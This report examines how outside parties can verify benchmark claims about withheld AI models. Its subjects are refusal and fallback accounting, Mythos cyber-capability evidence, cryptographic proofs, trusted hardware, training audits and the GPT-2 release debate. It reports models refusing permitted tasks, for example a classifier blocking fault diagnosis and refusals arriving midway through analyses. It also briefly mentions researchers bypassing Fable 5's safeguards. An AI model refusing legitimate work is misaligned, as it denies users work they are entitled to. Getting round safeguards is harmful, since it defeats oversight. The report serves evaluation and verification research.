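Testers lost access three days after the launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the order came after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with a particular prompting method. Anthropic had earlier reported that outside testers found no universal method of doing so in more than 1,000 hours. Both findings can be true, because a method can work on some requests but not all.

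Anthropic brought the model back under the same name with a new security classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two versions. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, Fable 5 fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8 per cent. Nearly all the loss was in diagnosing faults from the records of running software, where its score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 per cent. Its score for connecting pieces of software fell by only 2 points, and its score on a separate test of professional tasks slipped from 43.6 to 43.3 per cent. Mercor, which makes these tests, attributed the fall to the classifier. The results are consistent with that explanation, because a security classifier might well flag fault diagnosis as hacking. To check this, Mercor could count how many of the newly failed tasks had gone to Opus 4.8.

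In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which could pass flagged requests to either Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores for both options and the number of tasks affected. The table combines some of these results with those for Fable 5.

| Model and test | Score with fallback answers (%) | Score with those answers counted as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
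| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18 | 55.56 |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14 | 74.92 |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |

The count is especially useful for SRE Bench, where a fallback model took part in 195 of the 262 tasks. The two scores correspond to 60 and 28 completed tasks, so Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42 per cent. That is much higher than either published score, though those 67 tasks may have been easier than the rest. Nobody could have worked this out if Vals had published only one of the scores.

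Refusal rates depend on the test program as well as the model. LatchBio, which builds software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 per cent of tasks under one program and 16.8 per cent under another. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, often after it had opened the data. A tester who checked only whether the model accepted the opening request would have missed these later refusals.

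Testing companies also report refusals in different units. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models produced about 4 per cent of Fable 5.1's output tokens. That figure can't be compared directly with the 8 per cent of tasks it had reported for Fable 5, because one long answer can contain as many tokens as dozens of short ones. By then, its listed score for Fable 5 had also fallen to 62, from 64.9 in June. The test, the model or the way of running it could have changed between those dates, so reports should give the benchmark and model versions with each score.

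### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months before Fable 5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair weaknesses in important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, reviews the public evidence for Anthropic's claim of a leap in both finding software weaknesses and developing ways to exploit them.

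At first, testers seemed to disagree about whether Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they had tested different checkpoints. Some used an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version on 7 April. Results for both versions were labeled "Mythos Preview", so real scores could support opposite conclusions. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the best models.

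The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried the April version on simulated computer networks. On one network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. A difference of three successes to none between Mythos Preview and any one other model could arise by chance about one time in ten, so the result only roughly indicates how much better Mythos Preview was. But even one success proves that it could do the task, and Michaelov and colleagues think a closed model can support this kind of conclusion.

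Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement at developing exploits. The improvement is well supported, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic supplied some of the data, including results for one of the four benchmarks that Epoch credited with much of the gain. For another benchmark, Epoch had to use averages from a website for the April version, although complete records of the test runs were public for the other models in its analysis.

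Epoch was much less sure about the model's ability to find weaknesses. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses entered in public records was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Outsiders could confirm this increase without access to the model, but they could not tell how much of it came from a better model and how much from the money and effort companies had suddenly put into searching.

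The partner companies could see what Mythos Preview found in their own software, and they knew the code well enough to judge whether a finding was real. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated the model as good as elite security researchers but noted that it had found no entirely new kinds of weakness. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the latest models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but those models included OpenAI's. The companies did not publish a comparison in which older models searched the same code with the same budget.

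The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came closest to such a comparison, because they had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was noticeably better than the earlier tools. This is good evidence about curl but weaker evidence about other code, because the earlier searches had left little for any model to find. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had showcased. AISLE's result only partly undermines Anthropic's claim, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

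Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding weaknesses, but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview was probably more useful in practice because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which weaknesses were serious. A fair test would give it and an older model the same code, time and budget, and have reviewers check the findings without knowing which model produced them. Any Glasswing partner with access to both models could have run this test.

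### Who has a right to test

Few people outside a developer have a legal right to examine its model. The strongest powers are in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if it doesn't have enough information to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under the Act's original timetable, this power applies from 2 August 2026. University researchers can't use it to demand access themselves.

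The UK's AI Security Institute relies on agreements with developers and has no statutory power to demand a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess their most capable models, but it does not require them to give any particular evaluator access.

Independent researchers' access mostly depends on a developer's terms of service, and the developer can close the account of someone whose safety tests look like misuse. In 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people for good-faith safety research. Even a willing developer can't guarantee access, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

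### How to run and report a test

A tester can't remove the limits of a closed model, but can record enough for others to interpret the result:

- Record the exact version, the date and the service used for every run. Choose a dated version over a name that can change, and repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the study to catch unannounced updates.
- Publish the settings and the cost. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize's settings had put an OpenAI model at a disadvantage. François Chollet, the creator of the puzzles, accepted that companies could use different settings if testers clearly reported these two things.
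- Keep the raw outputs and logs, including refusals and changes of model. Others can then rescore the answers, calculate error bars or compare them with the answers of a later version.
- Give the number of refused or redirected tasks, the score with fallback answers and the score with those answers counted as failures. For long tasks, note whether the refusal came at the start or partway through.
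- Disclose who chose the testers, who paid, who generated the outputs, and whether the developer could delay or block publication. If the developer reviewed the manuscript, state whether it asked for changes.

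## Proving a result without handing over the weights

To prove a score without releasing its model, a developer first has to fix which weights the score belongs to. It can do this with a cryptographic commitment, a short value calculated from the weights that ties the developer to them without revealing them. The simplest is a hash of the weights file. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same hash under SHA-256, a standard hash function, so a developer that has published the hash can't later pass off other weights as the originals.

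Most proof systems use a Merkle tree, which lets the developer open a commitment one part at a time. The developer cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left, and publishes it. To show later that a block belongs to the model, the developer reveals the block and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a million blocks, that takes 20 hashes.

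The developer should also commit to any hidden prompt. Outsiders could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the prompt's hash, so the developer adds a long random string to the prompt before hashing it.

### From a fingerprint to a score

Suppose that in February 2019 OpenAI had today's tools and wanted to prove that the full GPT-2 correctly predicted the last word in 52.66 per cent of LAMBADA's 5,153 passages. For simplicity, assume that every last word is a single token.

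1. OpenAI publishes the hash of the weights. This shows that it had settled on one file by that date. Outsiders still have to trust that the file is the model in the paper, and that OpenAI didn't test twenty models privately and commit to the luckiest.
2. OpenAI publishes the exact passages, the format in which the model receives them and the scoring rule. It then can't switch to an easier version of the test. It could have tried several versions beforehand, unless an outsider picks the test after the hash is public.
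3. OpenAI runs the model on every passage and publishes each predicted token with a proof. The proof shows that the committed weights, run through a stated program, produced that token. Outsiders have to trust the mathematics of the proof system and the program that checks the proofs.
4. An outsider checks all 5,153 proofs, compares each token with the real last word and counts the matches. A missing proof counts as a wrong answer, so OpenAI can't raise the score by leaving out hard passages. This step requires no trust in OpenAI.
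5. When OpenAI later offers the model through an API, it attaches proofs to those answers too. They show that customers are getting the weights that earned the score. Without them, outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the tested model is the one it serves.

### How a proof can hide the weights

A zkSNARK is a short proof that a computation was correct, and it reveals nothing about the computation's secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combined proofs of a model's outputs over a dataset into a certificate that a model with fixed private weights had reached a stated accuracy or fairness score.

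Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose a developer asserts that multiplying grids A and B, each n × n, gives C. Repeating the multiplication the usual way takes n³ small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a list r of n random numbers and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

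This takes 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,600, the width of the full GPT-2, that is 7.7 million instead of 4.1 billion. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

This checker still needs to see A and B. Modern proof systems use a related method called sumcheck to reduce the whole computation to a few claims about random combinations of the weights, which the developer proves against its commitment. The random choices come from hashing the proof so far, so the developer can't pick convenient ones and no outsider has to supply them. For steps other than multiplication and addition, the developer proves that each input and output appear together in a fixed table. A zero-knowledge system also uses random numbers to mask the values it reveals.

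### What proofs cost in 2026

Early tools could handle only small networks. *NanoZK* (2026) tested a toolkit from EZKL, a company where two of South's co-authors worked. On a 64 GB machine, the toolkit got no further than a network width of 512 before running out of memory. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768.

The table shows how much proofs have improved since then. The zkLLM time is from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *zkGPT* introduced a system for models of about GPT-2's size. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a prover that runs on a single graphics card. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

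| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | One run of the model | About 22 seconds, on a CPU | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 221 to 226 seconds | Yes |

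Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, and FlashProve's work grows with that number rather than with the total parameter count. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Solberg reported 41 to 50 times for Sable, but measured against a slower engine built for the same arithmetic. Against a standard 8-bit engine, the factor was about 90, so the two systems' overheads are similar.

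This is affordable for a short test. If each LAMBADA passage took up one 1,024-token request, FlashProve could prove Maverick's answers to the whole test in about 13 hours on one H100 chip. That would cost about $40 at the roughly $3 an hour implied by Karpathy's $73 run. The proofs would fill 97 gigabytes, and checking them at 17 seconds each would take another day. Longer tests are harder because FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request. Solberg ran out of graphics memory on a 32,000-token sequence, and the agent tasks on which developers now compare their best models can be much longer than that.

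Sable would be a poor choice for a withheld model because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimated that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which is four runs of LAMBADA at one proof per passage. FlashProve hides the weights, but only for about 16 million requests, after which the developer has to make another 39-minute commitment.

Both systems prove results from a slightly different model from the one a developer normally runs. Models usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each step. Sable and FlashProve need exact arithmetic, so they replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. The whole-number Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3 per cent of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3 per cent higher. For two newer Qwen models, Solberg found differences of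 at most 1.6 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so a developer should publish that version's score.

Other researchers reduce the cost by checking only samples of the computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, but a check of a few values can miss a small change. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposed a sampled system that leaves the developer's usual floating-point engine in place. If a share σ of the work is bad, k random samples will catch it with probability

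1 − (1 − σ)^k

With σ at one half, 20 samples miss the fault about one time in a million. A developer working alone could keep generating proofs until the samples missed it, so Song used 315 samples to allow for a vast number of attempts. But under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. The method is reasonable for catching a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but much less suitable for a benchmark, where changing the final letter of a long answer can make a wrong answer right.

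All these guarantees also depend on the software. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs for FlashProve's protocol and one of its two checking programs. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all agree.

### Secure hardware

A developer can avoid most of the computation needed for a proof by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip maker. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how an outsider can check this signed hash, called an attestation, against the published fingerprint of the program's source code.

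*Attestable Audits* (2025) applied the idea to safety benchmarks. The auditor and the developer agree on a test program, which loads the weights, hashes them, runs the questions and calculates the score. The certificate ties the score to that program and those weights. This method has two advantages over a zero-knowledge proof. The program can run the real floating-point model, and the auditor can keep the questions secret from the developer.

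In return, outsiders have to trust the chip maker's keys and designs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's description of its H100 protections excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That matters because the developer, who benefits from a high score, may own the machine. In 2024, researchers demonstrated BadRAM, an attack that defeated AMD's attestation using brief physical access and about $10 of equipment. AMD issued a fix. An auditor could reduce this risk by running the test in a data centre that the developer doesn't control. Song adds that this kind of attestation does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

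Developers have so far used the technology mainly to protect secrets. In a design that Anthropic published in 2025, a server releases the keys to the encrypted weights only to machines running approved code. That server's checks ultimately determine what counts as trusted, and Anthropic was only exploring whether outside parties could check the code and run their own servers. A certificate that only the developer can evaluate helps the developer protect its own systems, but readers can't use it to verify the developer's benchmark results.

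### Why running the model again gives different numbers

An auditor working at the developer's premises might not need a proof, since the simplest check is to run the committed model again. But the results may not match exactly, because floating-point addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

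A server often changes the order of additions because it processes several requests together, and its programs may split a sum differently for a batch of eight than for a batch of one. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) credits a 2025 study from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with identifying this as the main reason a model can answer the same prompt differently even when it always picks the most likely token. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

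Thinking Machines also published programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *CoRun* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang offered a mode that does this, and DeepSeek used deterministic execution for its V4 model. *DiFR* (2025) explains that an auditor can then require identical results if the model, software and type of chip are the same. If any differs, the auditor has to allow for small discrepancies and use a statistical test.

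Determinism can slow down a busy server. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required it forced ten others onto the slower programs, and total output fell by 56 per cent. *LLM-42* proposes instead to generate text the fast way, recheck it periodically in a fixed order, and go back if a token differs. The slowdown hardly matters for a benchmark, because the developer can run the test separately from its customers' requests.

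### Checking claims about training

Claims about how a developer trained a model are harder to check, because small differences build up over many steps. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites earlier studies which found that these differences can change a trained model about as much as changing the random seed does. Thomas's two identical runs show that a small model's training can be repeated exactly on suitable machines, but an auditor can't count on this for a large model.

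Jia and colleagues proposed a way to check training in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer keeps a log of checkpoints, the data used between them and the hyperparameters. An auditor picks some steps, repeats them and compares the results with the log. In the notation of *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a step passes if

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is one logged set of weights, xᵢ the data for the step, g the training rule and θᵢ₊₁ the next logged set. The function d measures the distance between the recalculated weights and the logged ones, and ε is the tolerance for numerical differences.

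Within months, other researchers had shown how to exploit that tolerance to forge a log for a finished model. A forger can invent checkpoints leading up to the final weights, then alter the supposed training examples until each step lands within ε of the next checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described forgeries that took less computation and worked under a wider range of settings, and concluded that nobody could make the check provably secure without a better theory of how deep networks learn. A log that passes is therefore only moderate evidence of honest training. The auditor also has to see the checkpoints and data, so the method doesn't keep the weights from everyone.

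Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two defences. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, so it can't later choose convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. The auditor also checks that each checkpoint predicts the documents logged just before it unusually well, because a model temporarily does so for text it has just trained on. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. They are better at exposing false entries than at finding a small secret addition to the training data, since a few thousand extra test questions may barely change a large model.

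Zero-knowledge proofs of training could remove the need to show an auditor the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but each proof covers a challenge of only 512 tokens. A single GPT-2 training step used up to half a million tokens, so for now these proofs can only be used to spot-check a training run.

### What a valid proof leaves open

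A model that had memorised LAMBADA's answers could get a perfect score, with a valid proof for each of the 5,153 test passages. To rule this out, an auditor would have to search the training text for those passages and confirm that the developer had declared all of its training text. A simpler safeguard is to use a test written after the developer published its commitment to the weights, because nobody could have trained those weights on it.

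A proof also can't show that a test measures what the developer says it measures. OpenAI could have proved GPT-2's LAMBADA accuracy both with and without the stop-word filter, but readers would still have had to decide which number better described how well the model understood long passages. A proof doesn't explain why a model does well either; finding that out still takes controlled retraining.

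### Whether developers use these methods

As of early December 2026, no major developer is known to have published a benchmark score for a withheld model with a zero-knowledge proof or a hardware certificate that outsiders could check. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Maverick, whose weights Meta had already released, rather than on its own Claude models. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists four uses the company had in mind, including detecting tampered servers and helping regulators enforce limits on AI, but proving published scores is not among them. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference on secure hardware, which is meant to protect users' prompts.

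Immature technology is part of the reason developers rarely prove their results. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, judged that verification tools for international AI agreements were not ready to deploy, and proofs of long agent tasks face similar limits. But these limits don't explain why developers rarely publish even a hash of their weights with their scores, which would take minutes and reveal nothing useful about the model.

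## Deciding what to publish: replicators, developers and reviewers

Anyone who rebuilds a withheld model has to decide whether to release the resulting weights. Several groups faced this decision in 2019 with models like GPT-2, and they disagreed about what to do.

### Whether to publish rebuilt weights

Connor Leahy had promised to publish his copy of the full GPT-2 unless someone convinced him not to. He told Shevlane that he had thought OpenAI was a big organisation hoarding information out of greed. On a call, Jack Clark gave him more detail about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, including how Russia had used social media during its annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy was more worried about the harms but still inclined to publish.

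Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm. But he argued that much more dangerous systems would come later, and that laboratories would need to feel free to delay releasing them. OpenAI's caution was an early attempt to make such delays normal, he said, and Leahy was about to undermine it. Leahy changed his mind at once because he did not want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm.

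This argument doesn't depend on how good the rebuilt model is. Leahy's turned out to be worse than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He wrote in *Addendum* that someone might still use his weights as a shortcut to a better model, which is possible, but he had no estimate of how much computing that would save. Judged on direct effects alone, he should probably have published, because others could then have worked out what had gone wrong with the training.

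So Leahy's decision is justified only if the norm is, and the norm makes results harder to verify. If replicators always defer, a developer can shield a false claim from scrutiny by calling its model dangerous. Most of this problem would be avoided under a narrower norm where the replicator withholds the weights for a limited time but immediately publishes the code, the scores and the comparison with the original, which is roughly what Leahy did.

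The Brown University students published everything, including the weights. Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons. First, two master's students with no experience of language modelling had managed the replication, so many other people could do the same. Second, large language models were the best available way to detect text written by such models, so defenders needed them.

The first reason is only half convincing. Several other groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, but none had put a full-size version online. Being able to publish a model is different from doing it, and the students' upload did change what an amateur could get. It didn't change it for long, because Salesforce released a comparable model about three weeks later. (The Salesforce team knew of the students' model, so the earlier release may have made theirs easier to justify.)

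The samples OpenAI had published in May were enough to train a detector without the weights, but weights did help. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, reported in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019) that a detector made by retraining Grover's weights could tell Grover's news stories from human ones with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy, and flagged GPT-2's stories with 96 per cent accuracy without having trained on any.

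Those figures are less useful in practice than they sound. Suppose that one article in 100 is machine-written, and that a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of both machine-written and human-written articles. Out of 10,000 articles, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so most of the articles it flags will have human authors. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy. Publishing the weights helped research on detection but did not produce a complete defence.

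Zellers's team took a middle course, publishing its smaller models and sending the largest to researchers who asked for it, more than 30 teams in all. Zellers told Shevlane that the screening consisted of searching for the applicant's name on Google, and that a university address maybe helped. This arrangement is very good for verification, because many independent teams can run the real weights, but poor for security, because a single careless recipient can leak them. When Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, somebody put them on a public file-sharing network within about a week. Zellers also disliked having set the rules "in a completely unilateral way", and suggested that reviewers might study the code of a smaller model and then vote on whether the team should release its weights.

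Salesforce's CTRL was an original model, not a replication, but at 1.63 billion parameters it was a ready substitute for the full GPT-2. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) explained in *CTRL* that they released every trained version because openness and replicability are central to science. They also argued that self-imposed moratoriums have a poor record of controlling technologies with many uses. Instead, they had the release reviewed by experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society. The researchers also ran an exercise to imagine malicious uses, wrote a code of conduct, and asked users to email them about how they were using the model.

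The appeal to replicability is sound, since anyone could download CTRL and check its results. The argument that moratoriums fail is weaker. Salesforce cited history to support it, but several laboratories were withholding similar models at the time, and Salesforce helped to end that restraint by releasing CTRL. The safeguards on the release were also mostly voluntary. Keskar and colleagues admitted that the code of conduct had no legal force, and users with something to hide would reveal little in their emails.

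Shevlane estimates that OpenAI gained four to seven months, a range that roughly spans these decisions. Zellers's team started sending out the largest Grover at about four months, and CTRL was released at seven.

A replicator deciding today should treat the weights separately from everything else. Other people need the data, code, settings, scores and individual answers to judge the replication, so the replicator should normally publish these immediately. They can also be the most useful part of the release. The students' dataset, OpenWebText, still had nearly 500,000 downloads a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

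Before publishing the weights, the replicator should ask what they add to the models people can already download. If the rebuilt model is weaker, publishing it does almost no harm and may help someone find the fault. If it is stronger, the replicator should tell the original developer and name a release date some weeks ahead, as software security researchers do when they find a flaw. Neither the students nor Salesforce contacted OpenAI's policy staff before publishing.

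### The case for withholding a model

A developer's case for withholding a model depends on four premises: the capability is new, it is harmful, others will be slow to copy it, and somebody will use the extra time to prepare. Withholding the model takes away outsiders' check on the results, and if any of these premises is false, the public gets little in return.

Many language researchers rejected the first premise for GPT-2 because they saw no real advance in method. The model was mostly a larger version of one OpenAI had published the year before. Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that the results had improved a great deal even if the method had not. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on LAMBADA from 99 to 8.6. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, added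 that the hard step in technology is often showing that something can be done at all.

Zelikman and Howard have the stronger argument here, because a propagandist doesn't care whether the method is original. But the critics' point matters a lot for the third premise, because any group with enough money can copy a model that needs no new ideas.

The critics also suspected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Shevlane attributes this partly to how science gives credit. A powerful new capability earns a laboratory prestige and also makes its work risky, so researchers heard a warning about GPT-2 as a boast. Withholding a model makes the suspicion hard to dispel, because outsiders can't examine the model themselves. A developer can answer it only with evidence that others can check. Anthropic had such evidence when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, since the owners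 of the affected software could confirm the weaknesses the model had found. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was warranted in this case.

Hugh Zhang made the opposing case on harm in The Gradient's *OpenAI* (2019), an essay urging the laboratory to release GPT-2. Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Stalin's censors could erase his enemies from pictures because few viewers suspected it was possible, and Photoshop has done much less damage because people know about it. On this view, the best protection against GPT-2 was to make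 its abilities widely known.

Zelikman doubted the comparison. People communicate mostly in words and use pictures as support, so they can't distrust all text the way they have learned to distrust surprising photographs. Zelikman was also less worried about fake news articles, which GPT-2 wrote rather incoherently, than about large numbers of short comments that create a false appearance of public support. In the American dispute over net neutrality, fake comments sent to the regulator could be identified because they followed nearly identical templates. Someone using a language model could vary the wording with almost no effort.

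That danger was plausible, and it needed only short texts, which GPT-2 was good at. But OpenAI found almost no sign of misuse over the nine months it watched. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a lesson Clark later drew from the episode. Clark thought that people who understand a technology may foresee its harms correctly, but have a poor record of predicting when the harms will come and how large and severe they will be. A developer that withholds a model has to be roughly right about the timing, or the delay will end before the danger arrives.

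Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months, which was fairly accurate. He estimated that renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, and that trial and error might double that. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000. Coordination was never likely to extend the delay much further. Shevlane notes that the papers at one large machine learning conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, and that more than half of the papers had only university authors, whose departments have little power to stop them publishing.

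Withholding GPT-2 also slowed some groups more than others. Howard and Zelikman both pointed out that a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford its own model, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or middling skill and resources.

It is harder to judge whether anyone used the time well. The nine months produced better detectors and the partners' studies. Howard thought the extra time was valuable in itself, and compared releasing such a model without warning to publishing a software flaw before anyone can repair it. But defence needs people as well as time. Zellers complained that OpenAI had let journalists try the most capable version of GPT-2, while disinformation researchers at first got only a weaker one. Howard said "Frankly, I don't know" when it came to whether OpenAI should release the model, but argued that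 the broad community of people affected by propaganda would defend itself better than a few selected experts, and that most of this community could not afford to build the model.

Zelikman proposed sharing the model with non-profit institutions under contract, which is close to what OpenAI did. This partly answers the objection about defence but leaves the developer choosing who may study its work. Solaiman and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed a system that would vet researchers once and then give them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics databases do. They also warned against conflicts of interest when a company shares a commercial model. Such a system would work best if someone other than the developer did the vetting.

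Companies can also use their power to withhold models to suppress criticism. Shevlane argues that companies found it easier than universities to follow OpenAI's example because they already reviewed their employees' papers before publication. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher there, not to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected that it wanted to suppress the discussion. Gebru left the company during the dispute. Google said she had resigned, while she said she had been fired.

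Withholding a model also removes the usual way to check that a laboratory has reported its results honestly. Zhang thought nobody would doubt GPT-2's scores, because OpenAI had a good reputation, but pointed out that OpenAI had earned it by publishing work others could test. Even if OpenAI reported its scores honestly, a later developer might not.

For GPT-2, these arguments support a short delay better than an open-ended one. The capability was new in the way that mattered, but there was little evidence of harm, and competent groups needed only months to copy it. Zhang suggested that if OpenAI was worried, it should commit to releasing the model on a specific date. That would have kept most of the extra time to prepare, and researchers would have known when they could check the results. Zelikman objected that nobody knew how long lawmakers would need, and thought that a plain refusal did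 more to start the debate. That may be true, but if the refusal worked by getting attention, people who suspected a publicity stunt had a fair point.

The case for withholding a model is stronger when the harm is easier to demonstrate and the model takes longer to copy, as with the best hacking models of 2026. But withholding such a model also hinders verification more, because fewer outsiders can afford to rebuild it to test the claims.

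### What a developer can release without the weights

A developer that withholds its model's weights can still publish a lot of other information. The table compares how much each item helps someone checking the results with how much it helps someone trying to copy the model.

| Item | What outsiders can check with it | Help to a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Whether later tests use the same file | None |
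| Test program, prompts and sampling settings | Whether another model took the same test | None |
| The model's answer to every test question | Marking errors, error bars and paired comparisons | Slight, since others can train on the answers |
| Results of searching the training text for test questions | Whether the model might have memorised answers | None |
| Parameter count and number of training tokens | Claims about size and compute | Slight |
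| Scores from several training runs at a small size | Whether an improvement could be luck | Slight |
| A small model from the same family | Whether a replicator's code and data work | Moderate |
| Full hyperparameters and training code | Whether the description is enough to rebuild the model | Large |

The last row shows a conflict that no publication policy can remove, because the learning rate that lets honest replicators match the model also lets dishonest ones do so. A developer that withholds its training recipe for this reason should offer another way to check its results, such as supervised access.

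There is no such safety reason for withholding the first four items. In February 2019, OpenAI could have published GPT-2's predicted word for every LAMBADA passage, along with the program that scored them. Outsiders could then have checked the scoring, and the release would not have helped spammers.

### What conferences and journals require

Reviewers have more leverage than readers because they can ask for this material before they accept a paper. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency and ethics. But under recent guidelines, authors may answer "no" when asked whether their code and data are public, and reviewers should not reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to its contribution.

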